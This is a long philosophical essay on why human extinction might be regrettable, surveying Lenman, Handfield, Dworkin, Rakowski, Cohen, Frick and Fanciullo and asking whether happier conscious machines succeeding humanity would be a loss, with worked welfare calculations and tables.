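If attachment is the only reason to regret extinction, then extinction is bad only for people who live near the end. If philosophy stopped next year, it would make little or no difference to how Plato's life went, because others have pursued his projects for more than two thousand years. Handfield suggests that the loss could extend over several generations, but he assumes that a project needs to continue only for some substantial, finite time after a person's death. If the last people sincerely stop caring about what comes after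 them, even this limited loss may disappear, and attachment then cannot explain why an outsider should regret their contented end.

### The end has to come some time

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman compares the dismay we would feel at being the last generation to that of a couple who had hoped for children and discover that they are infertile. He thinks this gives us a reason to want humanity to continue after us. But the universe will eventually become too cold and dark for life, so some generation has to be last. Lenman argues that if that generation's disappointment is what makes extinction bad, then from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when extinction happens.

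Lenman rejects the objection that it would be sad for humanity to end while it was still young. A person who dies young misses stages of a normal human life, but he argues that human history has no normal length that an early end could cut short. The present will look like an early stage if humans survive for many thousands of centuries, and like old age if they disappear tomorrow.

Handfield supports this by comparing two possible histories of the human species. In one, a population the size of New York City's exists for a fairly short time. In the other, a population the size of a large town lasts for much longer. Each life in the first history has an equally good counterpart in the second. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. On the total view, the two histories are equally good, because they contain the same total wellbeing.

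The total view does not support Lenman when a later end would mean more good lives. His argument shows only that there will be one last generation however long we postpone the end. To conclude that a history of eleven happy generations is no better than a history of one, he also needs to deny that additional happy lives make the world better.

Handfield accepts that every history has a last generation, but he points out that each generation still has a reason not to be it. He divides the welfare of generation *i* into *p*, the goods that it enjoys by itself, and *s*, the goods that it receives when later people continue its projects. If *n* is the number of generations in the whole of history, then

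*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Suppose each life is worth 40 units on its own and 10 more if other people come afterwards. If generation A is the last, its members get 40. If A has children, its members get 50 and those of generation B, who are now the last, get 40. A gains, and B has no complaint, because its members have good lives and would not otherwise have existed. B then has the same reason to have children that A had. Postponing the end always benefits the generation that postpones it, without making the new last generation worse off than it would have been.

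This explains why each generation might resist becoming the last, but it bases that resistance on the generation's special interest in its own projects. An impartial observer has no such reason to care whether A or B is disappointed. Handfield notes that a benevolent observer would want A's projects to succeed too, so the reason has some impartial weight. But it gives the observer no grounds for preferring one history overall, since there is always a later generation in A's position.

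The partial reason can also conflict with the interests of future people. The Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years, and settling other solar systems would only delay the problem. Eventually, Handfield argues, some generation will know that all later lives would be wretched, but will still want descendants to carry on its work. In his notation, the next generation's *p* would be very negative, while the present generation's *s* would rise if it had children. If creating wretched people harms them, that generation might be forbidden to have children to save its own projects, and it would then have a duty to let humanity die out.

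### If happier minds come next

Suppose that conscious machines take over after the contented last generation has died. For ten generations there are 8 billion of them, each with a life worth 70 units. They add 5,600 billion units to the 480 billion in the table, for a total of 6,080 billion, compared with 4,400 billion if humanity had continued in peace. On the total view, the childless end was a disaster when nothing followed it, but with the machines it is now better than human survival. Derek Shiller has argued for replacement along these lines, on grounds of welfare.

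Sidgwick's condition already allows for this result, because he condemned the refusal to have children on the assumption that human happiness was superior to that of the creatures that would remain. If those creatures were happier than humans, his argument would no longer apply. The numbers might also be far larger than in the example, since, as Mogensen observes, software minds could be easy to copy. He adds that their lives might be extremely good or extremely bad, so on the total view the case for replacement depends heavily on which they would be.

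On a strict person-affecting view like Narveson's, happy machines are no improvement on an empty planet, but the last people have no complaint about them either. Benatar would think the machines worse than an empty planet, because each of them would feel some pain, and he wants an end to all conscious life. Of Finneron-Burns's four reasons, the loss of rational life and civilisation would not apply, because the machines would have both.

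Attachment favours successors who continue what we care about, however happy or clever they are. Handfield remarks that our welfare would not benefit if an unrelated alien species happened to produce the cultural achievements we had hoped for from our descendants. There has to be some continuity between our work and our successors' work. He does not think this continuity must be biological, so machines could provide it if they learned from us and carried on our traditions. Similarly, Mogensen describes how someone might count future beings as human, however strange their bodies and minds, as long as their values had developed from ours through changes we could endorse.

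Whether an attachment survives replacement depends on its object. A mathematician might be delighted that machines will one day prove her conjecture. The cancer researcher's treatment would be useless to beings without cells, although they might preserve the science behind it. A man who wants grandchildren would get nothing he wanted. If the machines abandoned all human art and science for other pursuits, the last generation's projects would fail as completely as if humans had had no successors, even if the machines were much happier than humans.

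Attachment to projects cannot explain why anyone should mind if machines carried on everything the last people had worked for. Someone who would still consider this a loss must be attached to human beings themselves, or believe, as Johann Frick does, that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

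## A painting, a species and an embryo: Dworkin's secular sanctity of life

The sanctity of life is ordinarily a doctrine about killing. It implies that killing a lonely old man would be wrong even if he no longer cared whether he lived. But nobody is killed when the contented last generation has no children, and the people who might have followed them have no lives to take. Someone who accepted only this doctrine could therefore condemn a massacre but have no objection to humanity ending in this way.

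Some religious versions go further. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) notes in *Life's Dominion* that in Catholic tradition, making love without the desire for a child is itself an offence against the sanctity of life. That would count against a last generation that used contraception, but not one that was celibate. Dworkin's own account of sanctity does not depend on God, and it applies to the human species as well as to individual lives. If it succeeds, extinction could be a loss even if it happened because people stopped having children and nobody's life was cut short.

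### Objections on nobody's behalf

Dworkin was writing about abortion and euthanasia, and he begins with a puzzle about early abortion. He holds that only a being with interests can have rights, and that only a being that is or has been conscious can have interests. A fetus is not sentient until near the end of the second trimester, so on his view an early abortion cannot violate its rights. Yet many people who want early abortion to be legal still regard it as a serious matter, and nearly everyone thinks a later abortion is worse than an earlier one, even when both happen before the fetus could be sentient.

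Dworkin explains that these people have a "detached" objection, which does not depend on anyone's rights or interests. They think ending a human life is bad in itself because human life has intrinsic value. In *Partisan For Life*, his review for The New York Review of Books, the contractualist T. M. Scanlon (1993) compares this objection to one against cutting down an ancient redwood just to see how a new chainsaw works. Cutting it down may wrong the people who would have enjoyed the tree, but it also seems objectionable because it fails to respect the tree.

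Neither an early embryo nor a person who is never conceived has interests. If an early abortion can be bad without being bad for anyone, then perhaps the end of humanity can be too. Anyone with a detached objection to abortion has already rejected the person-affecting view.

Dworkin also separates a life's intrinsic value from its personal value, which is its importance to the person living it. The Austrian philosopher Joseph Popper-Lynkeus claimed that the death of any one person, other than a murderer or a suicide, matters more than all the scientific and artistic progress in history. He told doubters to imagine that the person was themselves or the one they loved most. Dworkin replies that a person's life may matter more to them than anything else without having more intrinsic value. He finds it "ludicrous" to think a single death intrinsically worse than the destruction of all human art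 and knowledge. That greater loss might follow if the last generation died painlessly, even if no one died prematurely.

### Valuable only once it exists

Dworkin divides intrinsic values into two kinds. Knowledge is incrementally valuable, because the more of it we have, the better. A great painting is sacred, or inviolable. *The Sanctity of Human Life* (1994), a long critical review by Eric Rakowski, quotes a passage in which Dworkin says he does not wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but would be appalled if someone deliberately destroyed even one of them. Something sacred is valuable "because—and therefore only once—it exists". Dworkin thinks we value human life as sacred. It is not important that there be more people, but once a life has begun, it is very important that it not go to waste.

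Suppose that in one history Tintoretto paints forty canvases, and in another he paints forty-one and a vandal burns one. Both histories end with forty paintings. If paintings had only incremental value, and the forty were equally good in each case, both histories would leave the world equally well off. On Dworkin's view, only the second history contains a desecration. In the same way, we can regret an Earth from which humans have disappeared without regretting one on which they never evolved, even if the two planets look alike. This would explain why we do not grieve over Benatar's uninhabited island, without committing us to his antinatalism.

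Dworkin says that some things become sacred by association, as a flag does through its connection with a nation, while paintings, cultures and species are sacred because of how they came to exist. We protect even paintings we dislike and cultures we don't admire, he says, because they embody creative processes that we do admire. He sees species as nature's creations, and thinks most people would regard it as a "cosmic shame" if human actions wiped one out, not mainly because they enjoy watching the animals or hope to learn from them. Sacredness also comes in degrees. It would be worse to exterminate the Siberian tiger than a beautiful species of exotic bird, and nobody need mourn the extinction of the AIDS virus. Some things people make, such as cars, aren't sacred at all.

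A human being is a product of both kinds of creation. Dworkin illustrates this with two Greek words for life: *zoe*, meaning biological life, and *bios*, meaning a life as someone lives it, with its decisions and events. Even an embryo is a triumph of evolution, and if the parents planned the pregnancy, it is also the result of a creative decision. A grown woman has also been shaped by her upbringing, her culture and her own choices, and in those respects she is something like a work of art. Dworkin does not mean that she is literally one, because then we would value people for their beauty or originality.

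Dworkin uses the painting and the species to argue that atheists already believe some things are sacred. Someone can be appalled at the burning of a Tintoretto or the extermination of the tiger without thinking of God. He calls convictions about life's intrinsic value "essentially religious" because they address the same questions as religion, but he argues that a belief can do this without involving a god. Other philosophers doubt that the idea of sacredness can survive without religion. But Dworkin's version does not presuppose God, so it counts as a secular ground.

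Dworkin describes these convictions without defending them, and allows that they may all be "inconsistent superstitions". His argument therefore relies on consistency, and gives a reason to mourn humanity only to people who would already mourn the tiger for its own sake.

### Losing a species without wasting a life

Dworkin suggests that we deplore a death as frustration, by which he means that the "investment" nature, other people and the person have made in a life comes to nothing. An adolescent's death is worse than a baby's because the adolescent already has plans and attachments. A very old person's death is less tragic because that person has usually achieved most of what they were going to. Dworkin rejects measuring the loss by the years the person would otherwise have lived, because that would make an early abortion worse than a late one, and a newborn's death worse than a teenager's,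 when most people believe the opposite. It would also give us as much reason to grieve over contraception as over a death, since both result in less human life.

This does not happen to people who are never conceived because, as Dworkin writes, "there is no creative investment in lives that never exist". The contented last people live out their full lifespans, so their deaths waste little or nothing. Their projects might still fail for lack of successors, and Dworkin counts failed projects as a form of frustration, but this is the same loss Scheffler described.

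The species is different because it already exists. Dworkin says we treat its survival as supremely important for two reasons. We regard humans as the highest achievement of God's creation or, if we are not religious, of evolution. We also know that all knowledge, art and culture would disappear with us.

Dworkin does not think we owe humanity's survival to future people. As in Clare's case, our choices affect who will exist, so people born because of a wasteful energy policy cannot complain that it wronged them. He concludes that our concern for future generations comes from a sense that human survival and flourishing are sacred, and is "not a matter of justice at all".

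This explains how someone could see no value in additional people and still object if no more were born. A language survives only if children learn it, so someone who treasures Welsh may want new speakers for its sake, without thinking that a million speakers are better than half a million. Similarly, someone who thinks the human species is sacred has a reason to want more people to be born, but only as many as the species needs to survive and flourish. On this view, a childless couple does nothing wrong while others are having children, and the view gives no reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

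Dworkin's measure of waste applies less clearly to a species. A person's life has a natural course, which is why death at ninety need not be a waste. Lenman denied that human history has any normal length. If he is right, we cannot say whether humanity's end in 2200 would be like the death of an adolescent or of a ninety-year-old. A defender of Dworkin could treat the species more like a painting, which has no natural lifespan, so its destruction is a loss whenever it happens.

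How humanity ends may also matter. Dworkin's "cosmic shame" concerns species that die out through human actions, so it seems to apply more clearly to a generation that chooses to have no children than to one made infertile by a natural virus. Rakowski doubts that the distinction between human and natural causes matters much, and asks why exterminating the condor should be worse than failing to prevent its natural demise. If it is no worse, humanity's absence would be the same loss whether people chose it or a virus caused it, although people could be to blame only if they chose it.

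Rakowski also finds it odd to protect the human investment in a fetus from the woman who made that investment. The same objection could apply to the last generation, since everyone alive with a stake in humanity wants it to end. But most of what they would be ending is not their own work. They would be more like the owner of a Tintoretto who burns it than an artist who burns her own canvas.

### Is it really sanctity that people believe in?

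Nicholas Everitt, reviewing the book in 1994, agrees with Dworkin that it is ridiculous to ascribe a right to life to a fertilised egg, but thinks it "no less absurd" to call the egg sacred. Dworkin's comparison with works of art left him more convinced that the idea was indefensible. Everitt's objection is strongest against the embryo, Dworkin's weakest case, because by Dworkin's own measure an embryo embodies very little investment. The human species embodies far more, since it is the product of an immensely long evolution and of everything people have made. Someone could therefore agree with Everitt about eggs and still think the end of the species a great loss.

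Rakowski argues that Dworkin has misunderstood what most opponents of abortion believe. He says they think abortion wrongs the fetus, because it would in time become a conscious, reasoning person, and this potential gives it something close to a right to live. They do not think of it as they think of a painting or a species. Jeremy Waldron makes a related point in the London Review of Books. He asks what more Dworkin would need before concluding that human lives have rights, if we treat each one as important in itself and refuse to add them up.

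If these critics are right, the respect we owe to individual lives is ultimately respect for persons or potential persons. A person who is never conceived can't receive it, so the ordinary doctrine still doesn't apply to extinction that comes about because people stop having children. Dworkin's claim about the species would then have to hold without help from his claim about individuals. It could, because people who want to save the tiger are not usually thinking of the rights of tigers. The zebra experiment offers slight support for this.

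### Does effort make a thing valuable?

Rakowski's most damaging objection is that greater investment does not always mean greater value. Making a truckload of bicycles takes far more work than Van Gogh put into his sunflowers, but destroying the painting would be a much greater loss. The Nazis created a novel and elaborate culture, and its success made it more dangerous without earning it any respect. Tigers, insects and the AIDS virus are equally natural, so their origin cannot explain why we value them so differently. We seem to judge some things valuable first, and only then care about what went into them.

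Rakowski suggests a fuller explanation with four parts. People may respect something as a product of nature, God or human beings. They may also value it because it can enrich people's experience whether or not they want it to, because it is useful, or because it is scarce. We prize one condor above a dozen cows because condors are rare, and we take less care of a paperback of *War and Peace* than of a great building because a printer can easily make more copies. Most of this explanation depends on what things can do for conscious beings. A painting can no longer inspire anyone once humanity has gone, so on Rakowski's account much of the value of art would depend on somebody being there to appreciate it.

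Dworkin's best reply is to give investment a smaller role. He says only that we honour creative processes we find "important and admirable", not that value increases with hours of labour, and few people would describe Nazi culture that way. He then needs an independent standard of what is admirable, but a thing's history still matters once it meets that standard. We would not think a perfect machine-printed copy of the sunflowers a fair exchange for the original. A thing's origin may therefore explain why we should not treat it as interchangeable with others, even if it does not explain why the thing was good.

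*Intrinsic Value and Investment* (1999) objects on more theoretical grounds that Dworkin cannot keep sacred value separate from incremental value, and that investment is the wrong kind of thing to be the basis of intrinsic value. It blames both problems on a realist conception of intrinsic value. On the philosopher G. E. Moore's version, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, which for a painting include its colours and composition but not the circumstances in which somebody painted it. If the colours and composition make one painting good, a second with the same colours and composition should be just as good, so it is hard to see why two would not be better than one.

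Giving up Moore's restriction can avoid this problem. Shelly Kagan, whom the article cites, argues that a thing's relations to other things can contribute to its intrinsic value. In the terms used for Frick's view, an object may have final value because of its history. A widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, and an identical ring from a shop would be no substitute.

*Intrinsic Value and Investment* instead treats investment as something agents do when they adopt an end and plan how to achieve it, so losing an object can amount to losing part of one's past. This account fits human creation but not evolution, which adopts no ends. The article accepts that some things have intrinsic value independently of human investment and need a separate explanation. The human species, considered as a product of nature, is presumably one of them.

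### Investment without an investor

The word "investment" suggests someone who puts in effort and hopes for a return. Rakowski thinks the word does not suit nature unless one believes that nature has a mind. He thinks it suits God little better, because it implies that God has a limited supply of energy to waste.

Dworkin anticipates the first complaint. We regret the loss of an ancient language or craft, he says, although the people who created it never thought they were investing in anything, so a thing can be precious even if nobody intended to create it. But the comparison only partly answers the complaint, because the speakers of an ancient language had purposes, such as trading and telling stories, and evolution has none.

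Dworkin could drop the metaphor of investment and keep the thought behind it. *Intrinsic Value and Investment* points to a forerunner, the scientist Eric Ashby, who in 1980 called it vandalism to unnecessarily destroy something that we cannot create and that expresses millennia of evolution. On this view, even without an investor, the loss would be great because the process was long and nobody could repeat it.

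Ashby, however, regarded the creative process of evolution as sacred, not its products. Reverence for the process alone is a poor reason for preserving any particular species. *Duties to Endangered Species* observes that 98% of the species that have lived on Earth are extinct and that other species replaced them. Someone who revered only the process might regard humanity's disappearance as one more step in it. Dworkin claims that the process makes its products worth keeping. We can believe this without approving of everything nature does. As Rakowski notes, people think it more urgent to save a species when a natural disease threatens it.

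### Successors that people made

Applying Dworkin's account to AI requires some extrapolation, but his distinction between natural and human creation suggests how to do it. Artificial minds would be products of human creation because their designers would have made them deliberately. If they learned from human writing, art and science, they would also embody much of human culture. But they would not be products of natural creation the way people and tigers are. The table shows what would be lost in four cases.

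| Outcome | What nature created | What people created |
|---|---|---|
| Humans never evolve | Nothing is lost | Nothing is lost |
| Extinction | The human species | Human culture |
| Replacement by machines that continue human culture | The human species | Little, apart from what only humans can continue |
| Replacement by machines that abandon it | The human species | Most of human culture, though the machines are themselves a human creation |

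One of Dworkin's two reasons for valuing our survival was that knowledge, art and culture would vanish with us. If the machines that replaced us carried these on, that reason would largely cease to apply, and replacement would be a smaller loss than extinction. His other reason, that our species is an achievement of evolution, would still apply. Even if the machines were cleverer and happier than any human, making them would not restore the species that evolution produced.

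How much this matters depends on the relative importance of the two kinds of creation. Dworkin thinks people disagree about abortion because conservatives give more weight to the natural or divine gift of life, while liberals give more to what people make of their lives. If he is right, conservatives should find replacement harder to accept than liberals do, even when they are not religious, which a survey could test.

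Conscious machines might be sacred, even without any *zoe*, because they could have a *bios*. If they made choices, formed attachments and changed their minds about what mattered, they would help to create themselves as people do. Their human origin alone would not make them sacred, since Dworkin says the same origin does not make a car sacred. A million newly made copies of one mind might seem no more precious than a million paperbacks, but each would have its own history once they began to live separate lives.

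On Dworkin's account, humanity is already sacred, but the possible sacredness of machines that don't yet exist gives us no reason to build them. On the total view, their possible happiness does give us a reason. If people build them anyway, the machines acquire a claim to protection too, and anyone who regrets making them could not switch them off with a clear conscience.

Rakowski raises two doubts about putting so much weight on natural origin. First, people do not seem to value dog breeds less than species that evolved without human help. Second, human beings are part of nature, which makes their creations as natural as anything else. The second argument would make AI an indirect product of evolution, but it would do the same for a bicycle, so anyone who accepts it has given up the distinction between natural and human creation. Rakowski suspects that people who prefer natural species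 may really be worried that nobody could bring an extinct one back. In that case, replacement would be less of a loss if the machines could revive humanity from stored DNA, and still less if they did.

Rakowski also challenges the idea that what exists takes priority over what does not. Suppose Tintoretto offers to paint a better picture, but only if his latest one is destroyed. Rakowski thinks we should accept if we could not talk Tintoretto out of this condition and were certain the new picture would be better. He thinks we cling to the paintings we have mainly because we struggle to imagine what we might get instead and cannot be sure of getting it. If he is right, a guarantee of better successors would remove much of the reason to resist replacement.

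Exchanging one painting for another is a small matter, however, because Tintoretto's other works would survive. Replacement is more like destroying everything he painted to make room for a better artist, and it is less obvious that we should accept that exchange. Rakowski himself allows that we might think it specially important for walruses to survive even if we could replace them with less ungainly creatures. He suggests that a long history can be a reason to want something to continue. G. A. Cohen went further and defended a general reluctance to exchange existing valuable things for better ones.

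## Replacing something valuable with something better: Cohen and Frick

Suppose a sculptor offers to melt down a museum's fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast one that everyone is certain will be slightly better. Many people would still refuse, and G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, thinks they have good reason to. The conservatism he defends is a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could take its place. It is not a political programme, and Cohen himself was a socialist.

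### A statue worth 10 and a statue worth 12

If the old statue is worth 10 units and the new one 12, someone who cares only about the amount of value will see the exchange as a gain of 2, with nothing to regret. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes Cohen as saying that anyone who happily makes such an exchange mistreats the old statue as "a vessel of aesthetic value", a mere container. But we can also value the statue as the particular valuable thing it is. In that case the extra 2 units do not settle the matter, because the new statue does not bring the old one back. Cohen's bias toward existing value covers anything that has intrinsic value now, whereas Dworkin's sacred value depends on how a thing came to exist.

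Cohen distinguishes this "particular value" from "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow and arthritic. A friend offers them a puppy that would be livelier and better with the children, but to accept it they would have to put Jessie down. They have a reason to keep Jessie that a stranger does not share, because she is their dog. Personal value is therefore a form of partiality, unlike particular value, which gives even someone who has never visited the museum some reason to regret the loss of the statue.

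Cohen thinks human beings have both kinds of value. They are worth preserving because they exhibit "a certain form of value", and also because "they are us". He would not even want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because those traits are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. As Pugh and colleagues point out, this view does not require human nature to be especially good or part of a natural order. If evolution had made us very different, that would have been the nature to preserve.

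Cohen's principle would also count against replacing the planet of conscious machines with somewhat happier humans. People who find that exchange as repugnant as our own replacement can therefore appeal to it, though critics will say it merely presents status quo bias as a principle.

Cohen concedes that other values can outweigh the bias. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, the family might be right to put her down, though they should still lament her. Likewise, replacing humanity might be justified, all things considered, yet grief might still be fitting. Cohen also says that justice always takes priority over conservation, so his conservatism would not justify preserving humans if they could survive only by keeping conscious machines in slavery.

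### Why keep the thing as well as its value?

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things themselves, not just the value in them. But he doubts that this alone makes it wrong to exchange them. Suppose a collector treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses. She may care about each dress for its own sake, but it is not obvious that she has more to regret than if both had merely been useful.

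Cohen could say that our reason to keep valuable things is basic and needs no explanation, but we don't seem to have this reason in every case. Nobody needs to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing forever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but Nebel sees no reason to hold on to it when a slightly more pleasant one is available. If welfare consists of such sensations, this is awkward for anyone who uses Cohen's principle to resist replacing humans with happier successors. Defenders of humanity have to say that human beings are more like the statue than the sensation.

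Cohen's principle also has difficulty with restoration. Aristotle's second book of the *Poetics* is lost. Suppose we had a forgery by the medieval philosopher Averroes that was valuable in its own right, and could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks we would have reason to recover the original, but Cohen's principle supports only keeping the forgery, because only the forgery exists. Similarly, if machines had already replaced us, the principle would count against ending their civilisation to bring humans back. This may not be a flaw, since ending a civilisation of conscious machines might well involve killing them.

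Attachment might explain the bias better. As Nebel presents Samuel Scheffler's account, we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we value. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with a statue or a machine civilisation that doesn't exist yet. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also bases the reason to conserve on attachment, and adds that severing an attachment is painful. These accounts explain why people would resist unknown successors, but they give a last generation that has stopped caring no reason to do so. Nebel objects that we would also have reason to save a distant wilderness that nobody had ever seen or valued, even if something more beautiful could replace it.

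Nebel himself proposes that we should preserve a thing worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, its survival is good for it. Killing a friend to make room for a happier person would be bad for the friend, and the happier person would have no competing claim, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Nebel is inclined to think that friendships, ecosystems and works of art can also fare well or badly, but he does not insist on it. If only sentient beings have a good of their own, his principle protects living people from being killed to make room for better successors, but it does not protect the human species from ending with a generation that dies content.

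*Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds four answers in Cohen to why we should keep existing valuable things, and rejects three. It develops the fourth into a more modest view, on which certain features of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. This view wouldn't require us to conserve everything valuable, but anyone who applied it to humanity would have to say which human features count. If those features were reason and creativity, machines might have them too, and their civilisation would also warrant conserving once it existed.

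### Frick's argument for sustaining humanity

Cohen's principle is about keeping what already exists, but humanity, unlike a statue, can last only if new people keep being born. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) asks what moral reason we have to make sure of this. One answer is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Frick develops another in four steps.

1. Some things have final value, such as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.
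2. An appropriate response to a thing with final value includes a disposition to ensure that it survives.
3. Humanity has final value.
4. So we have reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Like Dworkin's view of the species, this gives us a reason to want some people to be born, but not as many as possible. If a population of 8 billion can sustain humanity indefinitely, we don't necessarily have a reason to double it, whereas on the total view a population of 16 billion with equally good lives would be worth twice as much. As Fanciullo notes, Frick also thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely in existence.

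The argument also suits people who accept the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They can hold this about each additional person and still want humanity to continue. John Broome has objected that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition can cancel out a real harm. Suppose a policy would add a billion happy people but take a year from the life of everyone now alive. If adding these people makes the world neither better nor worse, the policy's overall result may also be neither better nor worse. Frick discusses this objection, and a similar worry arises about humanity's final value if that value can make up for bad lives.

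Final value alone is not enough for the second step, because Nebel's pleasant sensation has final value and we may let it end. Frick's examples are better candidates for things we should sustain, since cultures and natural wonders can last a very long time without losing what makes them valuable. But a critic could accept that we should sustain them and still reject the third step. Perhaps human art and culture have final value, and humanity matters only because it produces them.

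Pugh and colleagues doubt that we can treat "humanity" as an existing thing, because what actually exists are particular human beings. If humanity were only the collection of people now alive, preserving it would mean keeping those people alive, and having children would not help. But institutions outlive their members without being abstractions. Cohen's own example is All Souls College in Oxford, whose identity he wanted to preserve even if a different sort of college would do more research. The college remains as its fellows come and go, and humanity could persist through its generations in the same way.

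Frick's argument explains why extinction would be a loss, even if everyone died content. It does not settle whether replacement would be a loss, because a machine civilisation might have final value too. If only the amount of final value mattered, we could exchange one civilisation for the other without regret. To explain why something would still be missing, we have to add Cohen's claim that one valuable thing does not fully make up for the loss of another.

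### Reasons from humanity's value and debts to the dead

Scheffler meant his infertility scenario to show how much people depend on there being later generations. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he offers several more reasons to care about them, based on our attachments. According to Fanciullo, he also holds that the value of humanity itself gives us "attachment-independent" reasons to try to extend "the chain of human generations" indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish. If there are such reasons, they apply even to the contented last generation who care nothing for what comes after them.

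In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), which Fanciullo quotes, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue instead that by allowing humanity to end we would "wrong past people" who made sacrifices for later generations.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies that it is ambiguous what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and that Kaczmarek and Beard rely on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence. Fanciullo finds her critique convincing. To see why the ambiguity matters, suppose a woman died in 1943 resisting an occupation so that her country's children could grow up free, and they did. If that is enough to make her sacrifice worthwhile, humanity's end in 2200 would not undo it. If her sacrifice also required humanity to continue forever, nobody could meet that requirement, because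 humanity will end eventually.

People have also made sacrifices for causes we reject. Many soldiers died to extend their country's empire, and we don't owe it to them to keep the empire going. A sacrifice seems to create a debt only if its aim was worthwhile. So the debt can't be what makes humanity's survival worthwhile, and at most adds to a reason we already have.

As with the last generation's attachments, whether machines could fulfill an obligation to someone who made sacrifices depends on what the sacrifices were for. Machines might fulfill an obligation to someone who made sacrifices for science, but not to someone who made them for his descendants.

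### A million lives

Fanciullo objects that on views like these, humanity's extra value could make up for a surplus of bad lives. Some figures make it easier to judge how serious this is. Suppose humanity's future would contain a million lives, each worth either +1 or −1 to the person living it. Extinction counts as 0, and humanity's continued existence has a fixed extra value of 1,000. If *g* of the lives are good, the value of the future is

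*g* − (1,000,000 − *g*) + 1,000 = 2*g* − 999,000.

This is positive when *g* is greater than 499,500. A future with 499,501 good lives and 500,499 bad ones would therefore be better than extinction, even though most people in it would have lives not worth living.

A defender could accept this. The bad lives outnumber the good by only 998 in a million, and Fanciullo admits that it is hard to judge confidently whether a future with barely negative welfare is worse than extinction. The welfare aggregation view has uncomfortable implications too, such as that a future with 500,001 good lives and 499,999 bad ones is better than extinction. But in that future, other people's happiness makes up for the bad lives, while in the first future, part of what makes up for them is a value that is not good for anyone. Those who think that only benefits to somebody can make up for bad lives will reject that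 justification, however small the surplus of bad lives is.

The defender could instead limit humanity's extra value to futures in which people flourish, as remarks by Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard suggest. On the simplest version, the extra value counts only if total welfare is not negative. But then a future with 500,000 good lives is worth 1,000, and one with 499,999 is worth −2. Changing one life from good to bad lowers total welfare by 2 but the value of the future by 1,002. Fanciullo also objects that the extra value would decide whether humanity's future was better than extinction only when good and bad lives were exactly balanced, so there would be little point in believing in it.

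This second complaint leaves out how much we should give up to prevent extinction. Suppose that 500,050 lives would be good, so that total welfare is 100, and that saving humanity would reduce the welfare of people now alive by 500. On the welfare aggregation view, that loss is too great. With the extra value, the future is worth 1,100 and the sacrifice is justified. The defender can also avoid the sudden drop by letting the extra value increase gradually, from nothing at 500,000 good lives to the full 1,000 at 600,000. There is no deep reason to choose 600,000, but that is true of any precise figure for a vague idea like flourishing.

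The remaining option is to deny that the two kinds of value add up to a single total. Fanciullo considers a version of this based on what Parfit called imprecise equality. Einstein and Bach had such different kinds of genius that neither seems to have been greater than the other. But they don't seem exactly equal either, because one more good paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Similarly, some futures with slightly more bad lives than good may be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good.

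Fanciullo replies that if all million lives were bad, the future would surely be worse than extinction. As the number of bad lives rises, some future must be the first that is worse than extinction, and he sees no principled way to say which. Imprecise equality may also be greedy in Broome's sense, since humanity's value would absorb some bad lives before the outcome counted as worse.

Frick need not treat humanity's value as a quantity. He describes a reason to sustain humanity, which bad lives would presumably either outweigh or cancel. Suppose I promise to meet a friend for lunch. If I stop to help at an accident instead, the accident outweighs my promise, but I still owe my friend an apology. If my friend releases me from the promise, the promise no longer gives me a reason to go. Perhaps widespread misery would cancel our reason to sustain humanity in the same way, leaving nothing to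 weigh against the suffering, but we would still not know exactly how much misery that would take.

Fanciullo acknowledges that he has not shown these views to be false. The boundary may exist even if we cannot find it. He prefers the welfare aggregation view partly because its implications are straightforward, but they seem so only because the example assigns every life a value of +1 or −1. In practice, applying the view requires deciding when a life of friendship and chronic illness stops being worth living and how much joy for one person offsets another's agony, and those boundaries are also hard to find.

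### How much better would a successor have to be?

A small extra value makes Fanciullo's objection milder, but it does little to prevent replacement. Suppose humanity's future would contain a million good lives worth 1 each, plus an extra value of 1,000, for a total of 1,001,000. A million machines with lives worth 1.002 each would be worth 1,002,000, so machines 0.2 per cent happier than we are should replace us. A larger extra value would protect humanity better, but it would also make up for more bad lives.

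| Humanity's extra value | How much happier a million machines must be | Good human lives needed for humanity's future to be better than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 0.1% | More than 499,500 |
| 100,000 | More than 10% | More than 450,000 |
| 200,000 | More than 20% | More than 400,000 |
| 500,000 | More than 50% | More than 250,000 |

If the extra value is fixed, someone who thinks that humanity should not give way even to machines that are 50% happier must also think extinction worse than a future in which almost three quarters of human lives are bad. The table also assumes that the machine civilisation has no final value of its own. If it had as much as humanity, the two amounts would cancel out, and any increase in happiness would be enough to justify replacement.

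Cohen's bias could be a rule about exchanges rather than an amount added to humanity's value. For example, the rule could require a replacement to be worth at least a quarter more than the original. It would then forbid replacing a statue worth 10 with one worth 12, but allow replacing it with one worth 13. If a million good human lives are worth 1,000,000, machines replacing them would need to be worth at least 1,250,000. The rule would not make up for any bad lives, because it applies only when the existing thing has positive value. However, it would not explain why extinction without a successor is a loss, so we would still need Frick's argument or the welfare of future people to explain that.

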